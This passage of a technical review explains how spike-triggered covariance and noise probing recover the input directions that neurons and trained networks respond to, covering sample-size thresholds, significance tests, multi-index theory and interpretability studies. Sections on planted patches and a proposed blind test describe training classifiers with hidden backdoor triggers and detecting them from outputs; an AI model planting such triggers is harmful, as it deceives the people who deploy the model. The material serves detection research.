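Detecting a variance of 1.1 in 784 dimensions therefore requires more than 78,400 selected inputs. With fewer, no eigenvalue stands out and the leading eigenvector is almost perpendicular to the true direction. The same condition applies to a variance of 1 − δ, where δ cannot exceed 1, so even the strongest suppressive direction cannot stand out unless there are more selected inputs than dimensions.

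Above the threshold, the outlying eigenvalue is close to (1 + δ)(1 + d/(Nδ)), which is larger than the true variance. The squared cosine of the angle between its eigenvector and the true direction is

(1 − d/(Nδ²)) / (1 + d/(Nδ))

The table gives the results for 784 dimensions.

| Selected inputs | Chance range | True variance 1.5: eigenvalue, angle | True variance 1.1: eigenvalue, angle |
|---|---|---|---|
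| 10,000 | 0.52 to 1.64 | 1.73, 40° | no outlier |
| 100,000 | 0.83 to 1.19 | 1.52, 12° | 1.19, 63° |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 1.50, 4° | 1.11, 17° |

With 100,000 inputs and a true variance of 1.1, the eigenvalue is only about 0.001 above the edge of the chance range, so it would be easy to miss. The direction would also be badly wrong, because recovery is still poor just above the threshold.

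Once the angular error is small, ten times as many inputs cut it to about a third. Schwartz and colleagues found the same rule, an error proportional to √(d/N), when they simulated a gain-control cell with 48-entry inputs. They suggest measuring the error by repeatedly resampling data from a short pilot experiment, then using the rule to work out how long the full experiment must be.

These thresholds make features that involve many directions hard to find. If a cell's firing rate is a sum of m squared projections, the variance along each is 1 + 2/m, so the number of spikes has to exceed dm²/4. With m = 20, the variance is 1.1, as in the example above, and the threshold is 78,400 spikes. A neuron that fires ten times a second would take over two hours to produce that many, whereas a small network can process millions of noise images in minutes.

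Testing a direction chosen in advance takes far fewer inputs than searching for an unknown one. With about 1,800 selected inputs, a variance of 1.1 along that direction is three standard errors above 1.

### Resampling tests

Real responses often break the formula's assumptions. Spikes come in bursts, successive inputs to a neuron overlap in time, and continuous outputs weight the inputs unequally. Unequal weights can be especially misleading because one heavily weighted input can produce what looks like a strong feature but is a copy of that input. For example, a noise image with 784 entries has a squared length of about 784, so one image that carries 1% of the total weight adds about 7.8 to the variance along its own direction.

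Resampling tests deal with chance directions by breaking the link between inputs and responses while keeping everything else the same. Schwartz and colleagues shift the whole spike train in time by a random amount, which preserves its bursts and pauses, and then recompute the eigenvalues. They repeat this 1,000 times to get distributions of the largest and smallest eigenvalues, and take the central 95% as the range expected by chance. They test the length of the STA in the same way. For a feedforward network with independent inputs, time order doesn't matter, so shuffling the outputs among the inputs is enough. Shuffling preserves the rare large outputs, so the test accounts for the misleading images described above.

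One round of this test shows only whether the response depends on the input at all. If it does, the experimenter still has to find out how many directions matter. Schwartz and colleagues remove the direction with the most extreme eigenvalue from all the inputs and repeat the test in the remaining space, where the chance range is slightly different. They stop when the largest and smallest eigenvalues both fall inside the range. In one of their examples, the test rejected the hypotheses that there were zero or two suppressive directions and accepted the hypothesis that there were four.

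Aljadeff and colleagues compared this nested test with a simpler one that pools the eigenvalues from all the randomised spike trains into a single range, and the two gave similar results on their data. They note that the main group of eigenvalues shows how wide the chance range is when the input is white noise, but not when inputs are strongly correlated. In their recordings from 22 salamander ganglion cells, the standard test found no significant directions in a third of the cells. Setting aside the coherent mode, the direction of highest variance, increased the number of significant directions in 21 of the 22.

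### Testing many units

A network layer may have 1,000 units. If none of them depended on the input, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 50 false discoveries. The Dunn–Šidák correction keeps the chance of even one false discovery at 5% if the tests are independent. For 1,000 units it requires each to pass at a level of

1 − 0.95^(1/1000) ≈ 0.00005

Aljadeff and colleagues use this correction when they try many ways of inverting the input covariance and keep the best. It is also needed when trying several transformations of a unit's output, and it was needed for the 220 frequency channels per neuron in the inferior colliculus.

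Measuring a probability as small as 0.00005 takes about 20,000 shuffles per unit. A faster way is to apply each shuffle to all the units at once, put the units on a common scale, and record only the most extreme eigenvalue in the layer. A thousand shuffles then give a usable threshold for the whole layer. This method also accounts for units that behave alike, which the Dunn–Šidák correction treats as independent tests.

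Networks allow a better check, because the experimenter can always generate more inputs. One sample supplies candidate directions, and a fresh sample measures the variance along each. Since the directions are fixed in advance, the standard error is again √(2/N). With 10,000 fresh selected inputs, a variance of 1.06 is significant even after correcting for 1,000 candidates. The fresh sample also corrects the first sample's overestimate of the variance. In the table, a true variance of 1.5 produced an eigenvalue of 1.73 with 10,000 inputs. Fresh inputs would have a variance of only about 1.30 along the same eigenvector, because it is 40° away from the true direction.

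### The best weighting of the outputs

The thresholds so far apply to methods that give every selected input equal weight. In 2025, two groups calculated how much weighting inputs according to the unit's output can improve on this. They studied the linear-nonlinear model with several directions, which statisticians call a multi-index model. They kept the number of directions m fixed while the number of inputs n and the number of entries d grew in a constant ratio n/d.

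Kovačević and colleagues analysed the matrix

(1/n) Σ T(yᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

for any bounded function T of the output. They reduced the problem to equations for an m × m matrix, whose solutions give the positions of the outlying eigenvalues and the angles between their eigenvectors and the relevant subspace. Their predictions closely matched simulations with 1,500 entries.

They also found the best T. Let v(y) be the mean square of the projection on a relevant direction among inputs that produce the output y. An output is informative if v(y) is far from 1, the value for all inputs. The best weight is

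T(y) = 1 − 1/v(y)

and, for the direction that is easiest to detect, an outlier appears when

n/d > 1 / E[(v(y) − 1)²]

For a unit that returns z², v(y) is y. This gives the weight 1 − 1/y that Mondelli and Montanari found earlier, and a threshold of half an input per dimension.

Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, approached the problem through approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that is provably the best of a broad class. Earlier work had found the smallest n/d at which this algorithm can start to recover the subspace if it is given a small hint about it. Defilippis and colleagues removed the need for a hint by replacing the single weight T(y) with an m × m matrix of weights and taking the leading eigenvector of the resulting larger matrix. The table gives their thresholds for several units, where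 z₁, z₂ and so on are projections on perpendicular directions.

| Output | Inputs per dimension | Inputs for d = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| z₁² | 0.5 | 392 |
| z₁z₂ | 0.59 | 466 |
| z₁/z₂ | 1 | 784 |
| sign of z₁z₂ | 2.47 | 1,934 |
| average of 20 squares | 10 | 7,840 |

Reducing the product z₁z₂ to its sign raises the threshold about fourfold. Continuous outputs have an even larger advantage in the last row. A cell that fired at a rate proportional to the same average would need 78,400 spikes.

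These numbers mark only the point at which the estimate begins to overlap the relevant subspace. For the sign of z₁z₂, a fraction 1 − 2.47d/n of the estimate's squared length lies in the subspace, so reaching 90% takes about 25 inputs per dimension.

The ratio z₁/z₂ shows why a matrix of weights can help. Each value of the ratio defines a different line in the plane of z₁ and z₂, and a single number cannot record which line it is. Kovačević and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 2 for this unit, twice as high.

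In 2025 Defilippis and colleagues supported their general result only with simulations and partial arguments. Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, proved the result and showed that no other bounded weighting of this kind, with matrices of any fixed size, has a lower threshold. Their optimality proof assumes that no output value forces a relevant projection to be close to zero. This assumption excludes some simple units, including z², although the earlier theory for a single direction covers z².

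Computing a unit's best weights requires knowing its response function, so the thresholds are most useful as a lower limit on the number of inputs a practical analysis will need.

### The generative leap exponent

Some units have no finite threshold of this kind, because no weighting of the inputs based on the output changes their mean or covariance. *The Generative Leap* (Damian and colleagues) uses a whole number k to measure how hard a unit's directions are to find. For a single projection, k is the polynomial degree introduced earlier. It is 1 if the mean of suitably weighted inputs can reveal the direction, 2 if their covariance is needed, and 3 or more if neither works.

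With several directions, the analysis can proceed in stages. Suppose a unit returns

x₁² + sign(x₁x₂x₃)

A first pass with the covariance can find only x₁. Once x₁ is known, one can subtract x₁² from the output and multiply the remainder by the sign of x₁. This leaves the sign of x₂x₃, which is cell B's rule, so a second pass finds the other two directions. Each stage is called a "leap", and the generative leap exponent k is the highest degree that any stage requires. Both stages here have degree 2, so k is 2, even though sign(x₁x₂x₃) alone has k = 3.

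Damian and colleagues show that the number of inputs needed grows in proportion to d when k is 1 or 2, and as d^(k/2) when k is larger. For d = 784, this is about 22,000 inputs for k = 3, 610,000 for k = 4 and 480 million for k = 6, each multiplied by an unknown constant. The lower limit applies to methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which include most known efficient algorithms for such problems. Trying every possible subspace would need a number of inputs proportional to d for any k, but would take impossibly long.

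Their own algorithm reaches this growth rate without knowing the response function. It builds a table of degree-k products for each input, multiplies the tables of every pair of different inputs, and weights each pair by how similar their outputs are. This weighting removes the need to choose T.

#### Why k is usually at most 2

Polynomials, intersections of half-spaces and ReLU networks all have k of at most 2. The easiest case to explain is a ReLU network without added constants, whose output doubles when its input doubles. Very large outputs can come only from inputs with large relevant projections, so selecting the inputs with the largest outputs raises the mean square along at least one relevant direction. Damian and colleagues needed a more technical argument for networks with added constants. An intersection of half-spaces is a convex region, so selecting the inputs inside it lowers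 the variance along some relevant direction.

These results depend on transforming the output. The unit z³ − 3z has k = 1 because thresholding its output reveals its direction, but its raw output does not correlate with any polynomial of degree below 3. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that training on one fresh input at a time takes roughly d² inputs to find such a direction, while a suitable transformation reduces this to roughly d.

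Ordinary training can come close to the better rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, proved that a two-layer network can learn most polynomials of a few projections from only slightly more than a constant multiple of d inputs. Early in training, gradient descent roughly multiplies each hidden unit's weights by a response-weighted covariance matrix at each step. This pulls the weights towards the matrix's leading eigenvectors and away from the noise, but after too many steps all the hidden units line up with the strongest direction. The proof doesn't cover functions that require several leaps.

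#### The exceptions

The standard exception is parity, for which k equals r, the number of perpendicular projections multiplied together. A single projection can also be hard to find. For example, the two-humped response z²exp(−z²) has k = 4.

Damian and colleagues describe such cases as brittle, because randomly remixing the directions is almost certain to give an exponent k of 2 or less. For example, parity of three projections becomes visible in the mean once the three filters overlap slightly. But even with a low exponent, many inputs may be needed. If each pair of filters has an overlap of 0.1, weighting the inputs by the output's sign shifts their mean by only about 0.05 along each filter. In 784 dimensions, it takes roughly 100,000 inputs before this shift is as large as the sampling noise.

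The constants can also grow quickly with the number of directions. Damian and colleagues give the example of a unit that adds r − 1 squares to the parity of r projections. The squares reveal the space that their directions span, but not the individual directions that the parity uses. Damian and colleagues conjecture that the number of inputs needed to find the rotation that gives those individual directions grows exponentially with r.

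### Where deep networks depart from the theory

These results assume few relevant directions, the same subspace for every input, and Gaussian inputs. Trained deep networks can violate all three.

The number of directions can be large even for a feature that seems simple. Suppose a unit applies one 4 × 4 filter to each of the 49 non-overlapping patches of an MNIST image, squares the results and adds them up. The unit responds to a single pattern in any patch, so it has 49 relevant directions, one for each patch. The best threshold for the continuous output is about 19,000 inputs, and a version that fired spikes would need about 470,000. In a real classifier, the relevant directions may fill the whole input space. The eigenvalues inside the chance range then belong to weak directions rather than irrelevant ones, and more directions become significant as the sample grows. *Optimal scaling laws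 in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) studies a model of this situation, a sum of many features of decreasing strength, in which each feature has its own threshold. With weights equal to the raw output, a squared projection a tenth as strong as another needs about a hundred times as many inputs.

A deep unit may also use different directions for different inputs, for example if early layers determine which later filters matter. The relevant subspace must then include every direction that matters for any input, although only a few may matter near any one photograph. Adding noise to that photograph can reveal this smaller set, but each photograph needs its own sample, so the total number of inputs grows with the number of photographs.

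The Gaussian assumption is the easiest to satisfy, because the experimenter can generate the noise. If the inputs come from a dataset instead, the thresholds no longer apply. Shuffling the outputs also doesn't rule out the false directions that non-Gaussian inputs create, because those directions reflect a real link between inputs and outputs. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) extends the idea of leaps to spherical inputs. It defines one exponent for the number of inputs and another for the running time, since the method that needs the fewest inputs isn't always the fastest.

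## Tests on trained networks

A trained network is in some ways easier to study than a neuron, because an experimenter can check the result against the network's weights. But most researchers who have probed trained networks with noise have computed only the average. Few have used the covariance directly, and nobody seems to have published such an analysis of an audio or speech network since 2020. Most of the evidence on how well the method would work comes from studies of noise averages and from networks whose second-order structure can be read directly from their weights.

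### Average noise images for digits

Borji and Lin carried out the first broad study in 2019. They used classification images, a technique from the experimental study of perception. An observer sees one of two faint pictures in heavy noise and says which it was. On some trials the noise happens to resemble one of the pictures and sways the answer. The experimenter averages the noise separately for each answer and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting template shows where extra brightness made one answer more likely. Apart from a constant factor, it is the STA with one of the two answers in place of a spike.

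Borji and Lin trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, to recognise MNIST digits, and it classified 99.2% of test images correctly. They then gave it a million white-noise images and averaged the ones that received each label. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy for a person to recognise, and they had begun to look like digits after 10,000 images. When given the ten averages, the network classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled a 2.

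The researchers used the averages as a crude classifier to measure how much information they held. They multiplied each real test digit pixel by pixel with every average, added up the products, and chose the average with the largest total. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Template for each digit | Real digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Average noise image from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
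| Average noise image from logistic regression | 47.6% |
| Average training image | 63.1% |
| Weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |

Logistic regression is a much simpler classifier that computes one weighted sum of the pixels per digit. Its average noise images did not look like digits. Borji and Lin suggest that convolutional networks may extract features the way human vision does, since the networks' templates make sense to people. The accuracies are a reason to doubt this, because the logistic regression templates classified almost twice as many digits correctly as the convolutional ones.

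One template per class can describe a logistic regression because each score applies the same weights to every input, whether noise or digits. The features a convolutional network responds to, however, may change from one region of input space to another. Its noise averages describe a linear trend in its responses to images that look like static, which may have little to do with how it recognises a 3.

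The last row of the table shows how much the noise averages lost even for the linear classifier. Most of this loss arose because Borji and Lin used only the labels, and the average for one label depends on the weights of all the competing classes. If they had weighted each noise image by the raw score for a digit, the average would have matched that digit's weights, with a sampling error of about 3% of the weight vector's length (√(784/1,000,000)).

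The network also labels noise images very unevenly. In a test on Fashion-MNIST, it was given a million noise images with some added structure and labelled 484,047 as bags and three as sandals. With only three images to average, the result for sandals is still mostly noise.

### Larger images and structured noise

The method did far worse on ImageNet, where the classifiers never assigned many of the labels to structured noise. ResNet152 never used 564 of the 1,000 labels, and its templates classified about 90 of 50,000 real photographs correctly (0.18%), compared with the 50 expected from guessing. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, but the templates are useless in practice. DenseNet201 never used 998 of the labels, and its templates classified 59 photographs correctly, which is within the range of chance.

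Borji and Lin made the structured noise with a method from research on human vision. They described every training image as a mixture of 960 wavelets (small striped patches of different sizes, positions and orientations), found the 250 combinations that varied most, and mixed these at random. Templates from this noise classified 35.5% of MNIST digits correctly, up from 25.8% with white noise. For CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy fell from 23.7% to 21.7%.

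Another test used a generator trained on digits just long enough for its images to contain faint digit-like shapes. About 100 of these images were enough to produce recognisable templates, but partly because the shapes were already in the noise. If the noise contains faint 3s, averaging the images labelled "3" will give something like a 3 even if the features the classifier responds to are only loosely related to that shape. Any correlated noise causes this problem without whitening.

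### Filters and planted patches

Two of Borji and Lin's experiments had known answers. In the first, they averaged noise patterns weighted by the responses of individual units and compared the results with the networks' filters. The averages looked the same as the first-layer filters, as theory predicts for units with a single direction. This was an easy test because a first-layer filter in these networks has only 25 or 27 weights, and a million inputs are far more than are needed to estimate them.

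In a second, more demanding experiment, Borji and Lin drew a small x in the top left corner of half the 0s in the training set and relabelled those images as 1s. The trained network worked normally on clean digits but classified every 0 with the x as a 1. The average noise images showed a strong mark in the corner where the x had been drawn. A similar test with a different patch on the 8s also succeeded, as did one on CIFAR-10, where birds with an H-shaped patch had been relabelled as cats. The average gradient over the training images showed the patch only faintly.

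Here the noise test revealed a deliberately planted feature without access to the weights. However, Borji and Lin knew where to look, and an average could detect the patch because brightening certain pixels always pushed the score in the same direction. They left covariance analysis to future work, suggesting it as a way to find the stimuli to which a network or a single unit responds.

### Units that an average cannot describe

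Other researchers have applied noise-based or similar averaging methods to trained networks. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* applies reverse correlation to both people and a face-processing network to compare what each relies on. *Constrained Parameter Inference as a Principle for Learning* (2022) fits linear filters to units at several depths of a seven-layer MNIST network, using decorrelated training images instead of noise. The filters looked more like digits in deeper layers, and some units preferred a digit or its negative.

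In some trained networks, the average fails for most units. Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023) trained a four-stage network on wildlife videos in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*. The first stage learned to predict the next video frame, and each later stage learned to predict the activity of the stage below. The researchers then estimated the preferences of units in the second to fourth stages by reverse correlation with binary pixel noise.

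In the second stage, many of the averages were clear striped patterns, like those of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge or bar at a particular position. Most units in the third and fourth stages behaved more like complex cells, which respond to stripes of a certain orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall, and their averages had little visible structure. In one of the comparisons with real neurons, 205 of the 300 units were more like complex cells. Singer and colleagues had to describe them with moving stripes, a stimulus chosen by hand.

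*Truly pattern* reports a milder version of the problem. It mainly studies neurons in rat visual cortex that respond to the overall motion of a plaid, a pattern made of two sets of stripes moving in different directions. Other neurons respond to the motion of each set separately. Models built from the STA correctly classified most of the 58 neurons that respond to each set separately, but none of the 17 that respond to the overall motion. The study also examined DorsalNet, a six-layer network trained to estimate its own motion through a simulated world from visual input. There too, the STA described the units that respond to overall motion less well.

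Units like these are the obvious ones to test with spike-triggered covariance. A third-stage unit in the network of Singer and colleagues receives input from 61 × 61 pixels over 13 frames, or 48,373 numbers. Its covariance matrix would take up a manageable 9.4 gigabytes or so. The experimenter would have to replace the two-valued noise with Gaussian noise, though, to avoid false directions.

### The covariance on a trained model of visual cortex

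*Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (Richert, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) predates all of these studies and is rare in applying the covariance directly to a trained network. The network is a four-level model of the visual cortex, trained on 2.8 hours of nature documentaries, repeated ten times. At the lowest level, each part of the model receives a colour patch of 10 by 10 pixels, or 300 numbers. A layer of 400 "simple" units represents the patch, with about 70 active at a time. Another 400 "complex" units learn to predict which simple units will be active in the next frame.

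A moving edge activates one simple unit after another, so training on prediction should make a complex unit respond to the same edge at several positions. To check this, Richert and colleagues showed the model 500,000 random colour frames and computed the covariance for complex units at the lowest level. Each of the four examples they present had several excitatory directions with similar orientations or colours but different positions of the light and dark bands. Each also had suppressive directions that differed from the excitatory ones in location or preferred pattern. They conclude that the units are complex cells by the usual standards of biology.

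With 300 dimensions and 500,000 equally weighted frames, chance eigenvalues lie between about 0.95 and 1.05, so the sample was large enough. Leaving the average in the covariance also does little harm, because it can add at most one excitatory direction. One of the four units had a single dominant excitatory direction, which could be this artefact. The other three did not, so they must depend on more than one direction.

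Richert and colleagues showed that the complex units they analyzed have second-order preferences, but not that they found all of them or that each eigenvector corresponds to some part of the model. They had all the learned weights, and for other complex units they display the 16 simple units that contribute most, but they did not compare a unit's eigenvectors with the simple units that feed it.

Even inspecting the weights would have given only a partial answer. The model keeps the number of active simple units fixed, so a pattern that activates some of them deactivates others. A suppressive direction could come from this competition instead of from a negative weight. Complex units also receive signals from neighbouring patches, from the level above, and from their own layer's activity in the previous frame, so their responses depend partly on earlier frames, much as a neuron's response depends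 on its recent spikes.

### The limit of unlimited samples

For a network with one hidden layer, one can calculate what the covariance would converge to without sampling random inputs. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the linear and quadratic functions that best approximate such a network's output, in least squared error, when the inputs are Gaussian. For white noise of variance 1, the best quadratic is the second-order Wiener expansion, so its coefficients are the b and M that a black-box experiment estimates from samples.

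The derivation works because a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian, and each hidden unit applies its nonlinear function to one such sum. Stein's lemma and a generalisation of it then reduce an average over hundreds of dimensions to averages over one dimension, which have exact formulas for ReLU and for a smooth alternative called GELU. The formulas also cover inputs with any mean and covariance, as well as gated units, which apply a nonlinear function to one weighted sum and multiply the result by another.

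Belrose and Rigg tested the approximations on a ReLU network trained on MNIST. The test inputs came from a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions, one for each digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images. On these inputs, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Because the inputs were not white noise, this result does not show how well the plain white-noise estimate would do.

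The exact solution for that mixture was impractical to compute. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 squares and pairwise products, and the solution requires a table of how these vary together, with about 95 billion entries. For white noise, nearly all the entries are zero, which makes the problem easy. Belrose and Rigg therefore got the 95% figure by starting from the white-noise solution and adjusting it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

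A high percentage also does not mean that a network computes something quadratic. The next table gives exact figures for single rectified units with white-noise inputs.

| Unit | Variance explained by linear part | Added by quadratic part | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, z) | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| max(0, z − 1) | 37% | 43% | 20% |
| max(0, z − 2) | 9% | 26% | 65% |

A quadratic describes a rectifier well if the rectifier is active half the time, but poorly if it is rarely active. The 95% figure is therefore unremarkable for a network of rectifiers if most of them are often active. It would be a mistake to expect the same for units that respond only to something rare.

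Changes during training give better evidence of quadratic structure. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the best linear approximation to the network got steadily worse, while the best quadratic approximation stayed about as good. Second-order statistics could therefore capture most of the complexity the network gained over this period. The leading eigenvector for the digit 3 was easiest to recognise between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. After that, the network began to overfit and artefacts appeared in the eigenvector's image.

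Belrose and Rigg also checked whether the network depends on the directions they found. They split the linear approximation into ten components and erased them from every test image, strongest first. With four erased, the original network classified fewer than half the images correctly. With all ten erased, it did no better than guessing, although a person could still read the digits. Ten random directions would contain on average only 1.3% of an image's squared length, so erasing those should make little difference. This is strong evidence that the network depends on the linear directions when it classifies real digits. Belrose and Rigg did not run this test on the quadratic eigenvectors.

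The formulas apply to one hidden layer at a time and need the weights, so they cannot replace a black-box probe of a deep network, but they are useful for checking one. If an experimenter estimates M from a million noise images, any difference from the exact M is due to sampling or a programming mistake.

### Networks that are exactly quadratic

In a bilinear layer there is no approximation to worry about. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (w·x)(v·x), and applies no other nonlinear function. A class score adds up many such products, so it can always be written as

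y = xᵀQx

where Q is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. The Hessian is 2Q at every input. With Gaussian white noise, M is therefore exactly 2Q and b is zero. If the layer adds constants to its weighted sums, these change b but leave M alone.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) proposed using bilinear layers because their weights are easier to interpret. In language models, these layers perform better than ReLU layers and almost as well as the gated layers in common use. Pearce and colleagues computed Q directly and looked at its eigenvectors without probing with noise, but their results still show what a successful probe should find.

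In networks trained on MNIST, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large. The leading eigenvectors looked like pen strokes. For the digit 5, two of them detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions. When Pearce and colleagues trained the same network several times, the top eigenvectors from different runs had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means identical directions). Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The assumption of a small relevant subspace therefore holds well, at least for this task.

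#### A task with a hidden rule

One of their experiments used a classifier whose labelling rule was already known. Stephen Casper had challenged interpretability researchers in 2023 to work out the rule. The classifier answered "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its negative, with light and dark exchanged. Measured from mid-grey, the negative is the same pattern with the opposite sign, so the rule is close to a threshold on a squared projection. This is the kind of quadratic feature that an average over noise would miss.

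Earlier researchers had solved the challenge by combining several methods with the original training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues could not apply their analysis to Casper's network, which had a conventional design, so they trained a bilinear one on the same rule. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector matched the hidden image. The smaller eigenvalues reflected overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation (training measures that discourage overfitting). The covariance method does not need bilinear layers, so the same challenge would be a good test of it on both networks.

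Such a test has to compare its results with the network's weights as well as with the intended rule, because the network may have learned something besides the rule, and a probe that detects this is working correctly. In MNIST networks trained without regularisation, for example, some overfitted eigenvectors depended on pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always blank in real digits. White noise varies these pixels as much as any others, so a probe would report them even though they hardly affect the network on normal images.

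#### Products in a language model

Pearce and colleagues also trained small language models with bilinear layers. They used auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a model trained on children's stories, one output feature was active on words such as "not" when the next word was likely to be positive. This feature depended on the product of two signals, negation and negative sentiment, so neither was enough alone.

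The matrix Q for this feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two projections produces such a pair, with opposite signs. If the feature were exactly one such product, the cosine similarity of its two directions would be −0.03, so they would be almost perpendicular. Predictions from the two eigenvectors together had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity.

Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example because it was clear. Across larger sets of features in three language models, though, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 when the feature was active, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. A covariance probe of such a layer would have a few strong directions to find, but it would need noise in the layer's activations rather than in the text.

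### A blind test

None of these studies shows that the covariance can reveal an unknown feature in a trained network from inputs and outputs alone. Dehghani's simulation had a known filter but no training. SmoothHess estimates a similar matrix for trained networks, but from gradients. Richert and colleagues used the covariance on a trained model but did not check the resulting directions against the weights.

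The missing experiment is a blind test, which would take few resources. One group trains a set of networks and keeps the details secret. A second group may submit any inputs but receives only the scores. Before starting, the second group fixes the noise size, the number of inputs, the transformations of the output and the significance test. It then reports how many directions it found, what they are, and whether each raises or lowers the score. The set should include several kinds of network, because each can reveal a different fault.

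| Network | Known answer | What a wrong report would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, trained on digits | M = 2Q | too few inputs, or a mistake in the method |
| One hidden ReLU layer | M from the closed formulas | the same, for units with sharp bends |
| Deep, with a planted quadratic feature | the planted feature | features that the average curvature misses |
| Purely linear | no quadratic feature | false positives |

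A variant of the planted patch could test the deep network. Suppose the digits have a mid-grey background, and two corner pixels of every image are light or dark at random. The first group relabels the 0s as 1s whenever the two corners match. This is cell B's rule, with pixels in place of moments of sound. Two light corners and two dark corners satisfy the rule equally well, so the noise added to pictures of 0s should average to no mark in either corner. In the matrix M for the "1" score, the entry for that pair of pixels should be positive.

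The number of images the second group needs depends on how it searches. If the product of the two corners accounts for 1% of the variance in the score, it takes about 78,000 noise images to begin detecting the feature from the eigenvectors. Looking for unusually large single entries in M takes far fewer images when a feature involves only two pixels. About 2,700 are enough to bring the expected entry up to the 5% significance level, even after a correction for all 306,936 pairs. The eigenvectors work better for a feature spread over many pixels, such as a pen stroke. If a squared projection explains 1% of the variance, the eigenvectors begin to indicate its direction at about 39,000 images, and about 390,000 would give an eigenvector with 90% of its squared length along the true direction.

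The bilinear networks of Pearce and colleagues pass the image through a matrix E before the bilinear layer, so in terms of pixels M is 2EᵀQE. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular in pixel space, but those of Q, translated into pixels, generally are not. A perfect probe could therefore appear to fail if the judges compared individual eigenvectors. They should compare the whole matrices, or the subspaces that the leading eigenvectors span.

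*Dissecting cascade computational components in spiking neural networks* is a useful precedent for scoring individual parts. It simulates a complex cell that receives its input through two layers, the first of which has eight cells. It then tries to recover the activity of those eight cells from the final cell's spikes alone, using matrix factorisation instead of spike-triggered covariance. It measures success by the correlation between the recovered and true spike trains.

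For the deep network, the judges should also confirm that the network learned the planted feature by changing the two corners directly and observing the score. Training sometimes fails to produce the intended rule, and the judges should not penalize a probe for missing a feature that the network never learned.

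## From recovered directions to individual features

The relevant subspace shows which input patterns affect a unit, but not how the unit groups them into features. The eigenvectors of M are only one set of axes for that subspace. They are perpendicular because M is symmetric, but a network's filters need not be. Many sets of filters give the same M, so choosing among them requires further assumptions or information from elsewhere in the network.

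### Two filters 60 degrees apart

Suppose a unit returns

y = (u·x)² + (v·x)²

where u and v have length 1 and are 60° apart, so u·v = 0.5. With Gaussian white noise of variance 1, M = 2uuᵀ + 2vvᵀ. Multiplying M by u + v gives 3(u + v), and multiplying it by u − v gives u − v. The eigenvectors therefore lie along the sum and the difference of the two filters, with eigenvalues 3 and 1. The sum is 30° from each filter and the difference is 60° from each, so neither eigenvector matches a filter.

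Other pairs of filters compute exactly the same function, so more data would not single out one pair. All rows of the table describe the same unit. The weights multiply the squared projections onto vectors of length 1.

| Directions, as angles from u | Weights | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 60° (u and v) | 1 and 1 | 60° |
| 12° and 75° | 1.25 and 0.75 | 63° |
| 21° and 95° | 1.43 and 0.57 | 74° |
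| 30° and 120° (the eigenvectors) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 90° |

Someone who knew that the unit had two filters of equal weight could pick out the first row. With three or more filters, knowing that the weights are equal is generally not enough. It doesn't help with two perpendicular filters either, because any perpendicular pair in the plane fits equally well. Even the number of filters is uncertain in that case, since three filters at 0°, 60° and 120°, each with weight 2/3, would give the same output as the two perpendicular ones.

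When eigenvalues are nearly equal, their eigenvectors are hard to estimate accurately from a finite sample. If the filters were 85° apart, the eigenvalues would be 2.17 and 1.83. With 10,000 noise inputs, sampling error would typically rotate the eigenvectors by about 8°.

Some of this ambiguity comes from the squaring. A unit that returns max(0, u·x) + max(0, v·x) has the same two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0.60 and 0.20, but its output contains enough information to separate the filters. As the input moves around a circle in the plane, the output bends sharply wherever the input is perpendicular to u or v. An experimenter could use the covariance to find the plane and then work out both filters from the positions of the bends.

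### The general result for quadratic units

Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, show that any quadratic function is equivalent to a two-layer network. It can take the form

g(x) = ‖A₊x‖² − ‖A₋x‖² + f·x + c

where the rows of A₊ are excitatory filters, the rows of A₋ are inhibitory filters, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Rotating or reflecting the vector A₊x doesn't change its length, so the rotated filters give the same output. Berkes and Wiskott conclude that the network is unique only up to one such transformation of the excitatory filters and another of the inhibitory ones. With 20 excitatory filters, a rotation has 190 free angles.

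The choice of filters is even freer if excitatory and inhibitory filters can overlap. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals the earlier difference of squares, but it also equals ¼(2x₁ + ½x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − ½x₂)². The excitatory and inhibitory filters in this second version both differ from the earlier ones, and they are only 28° apart.

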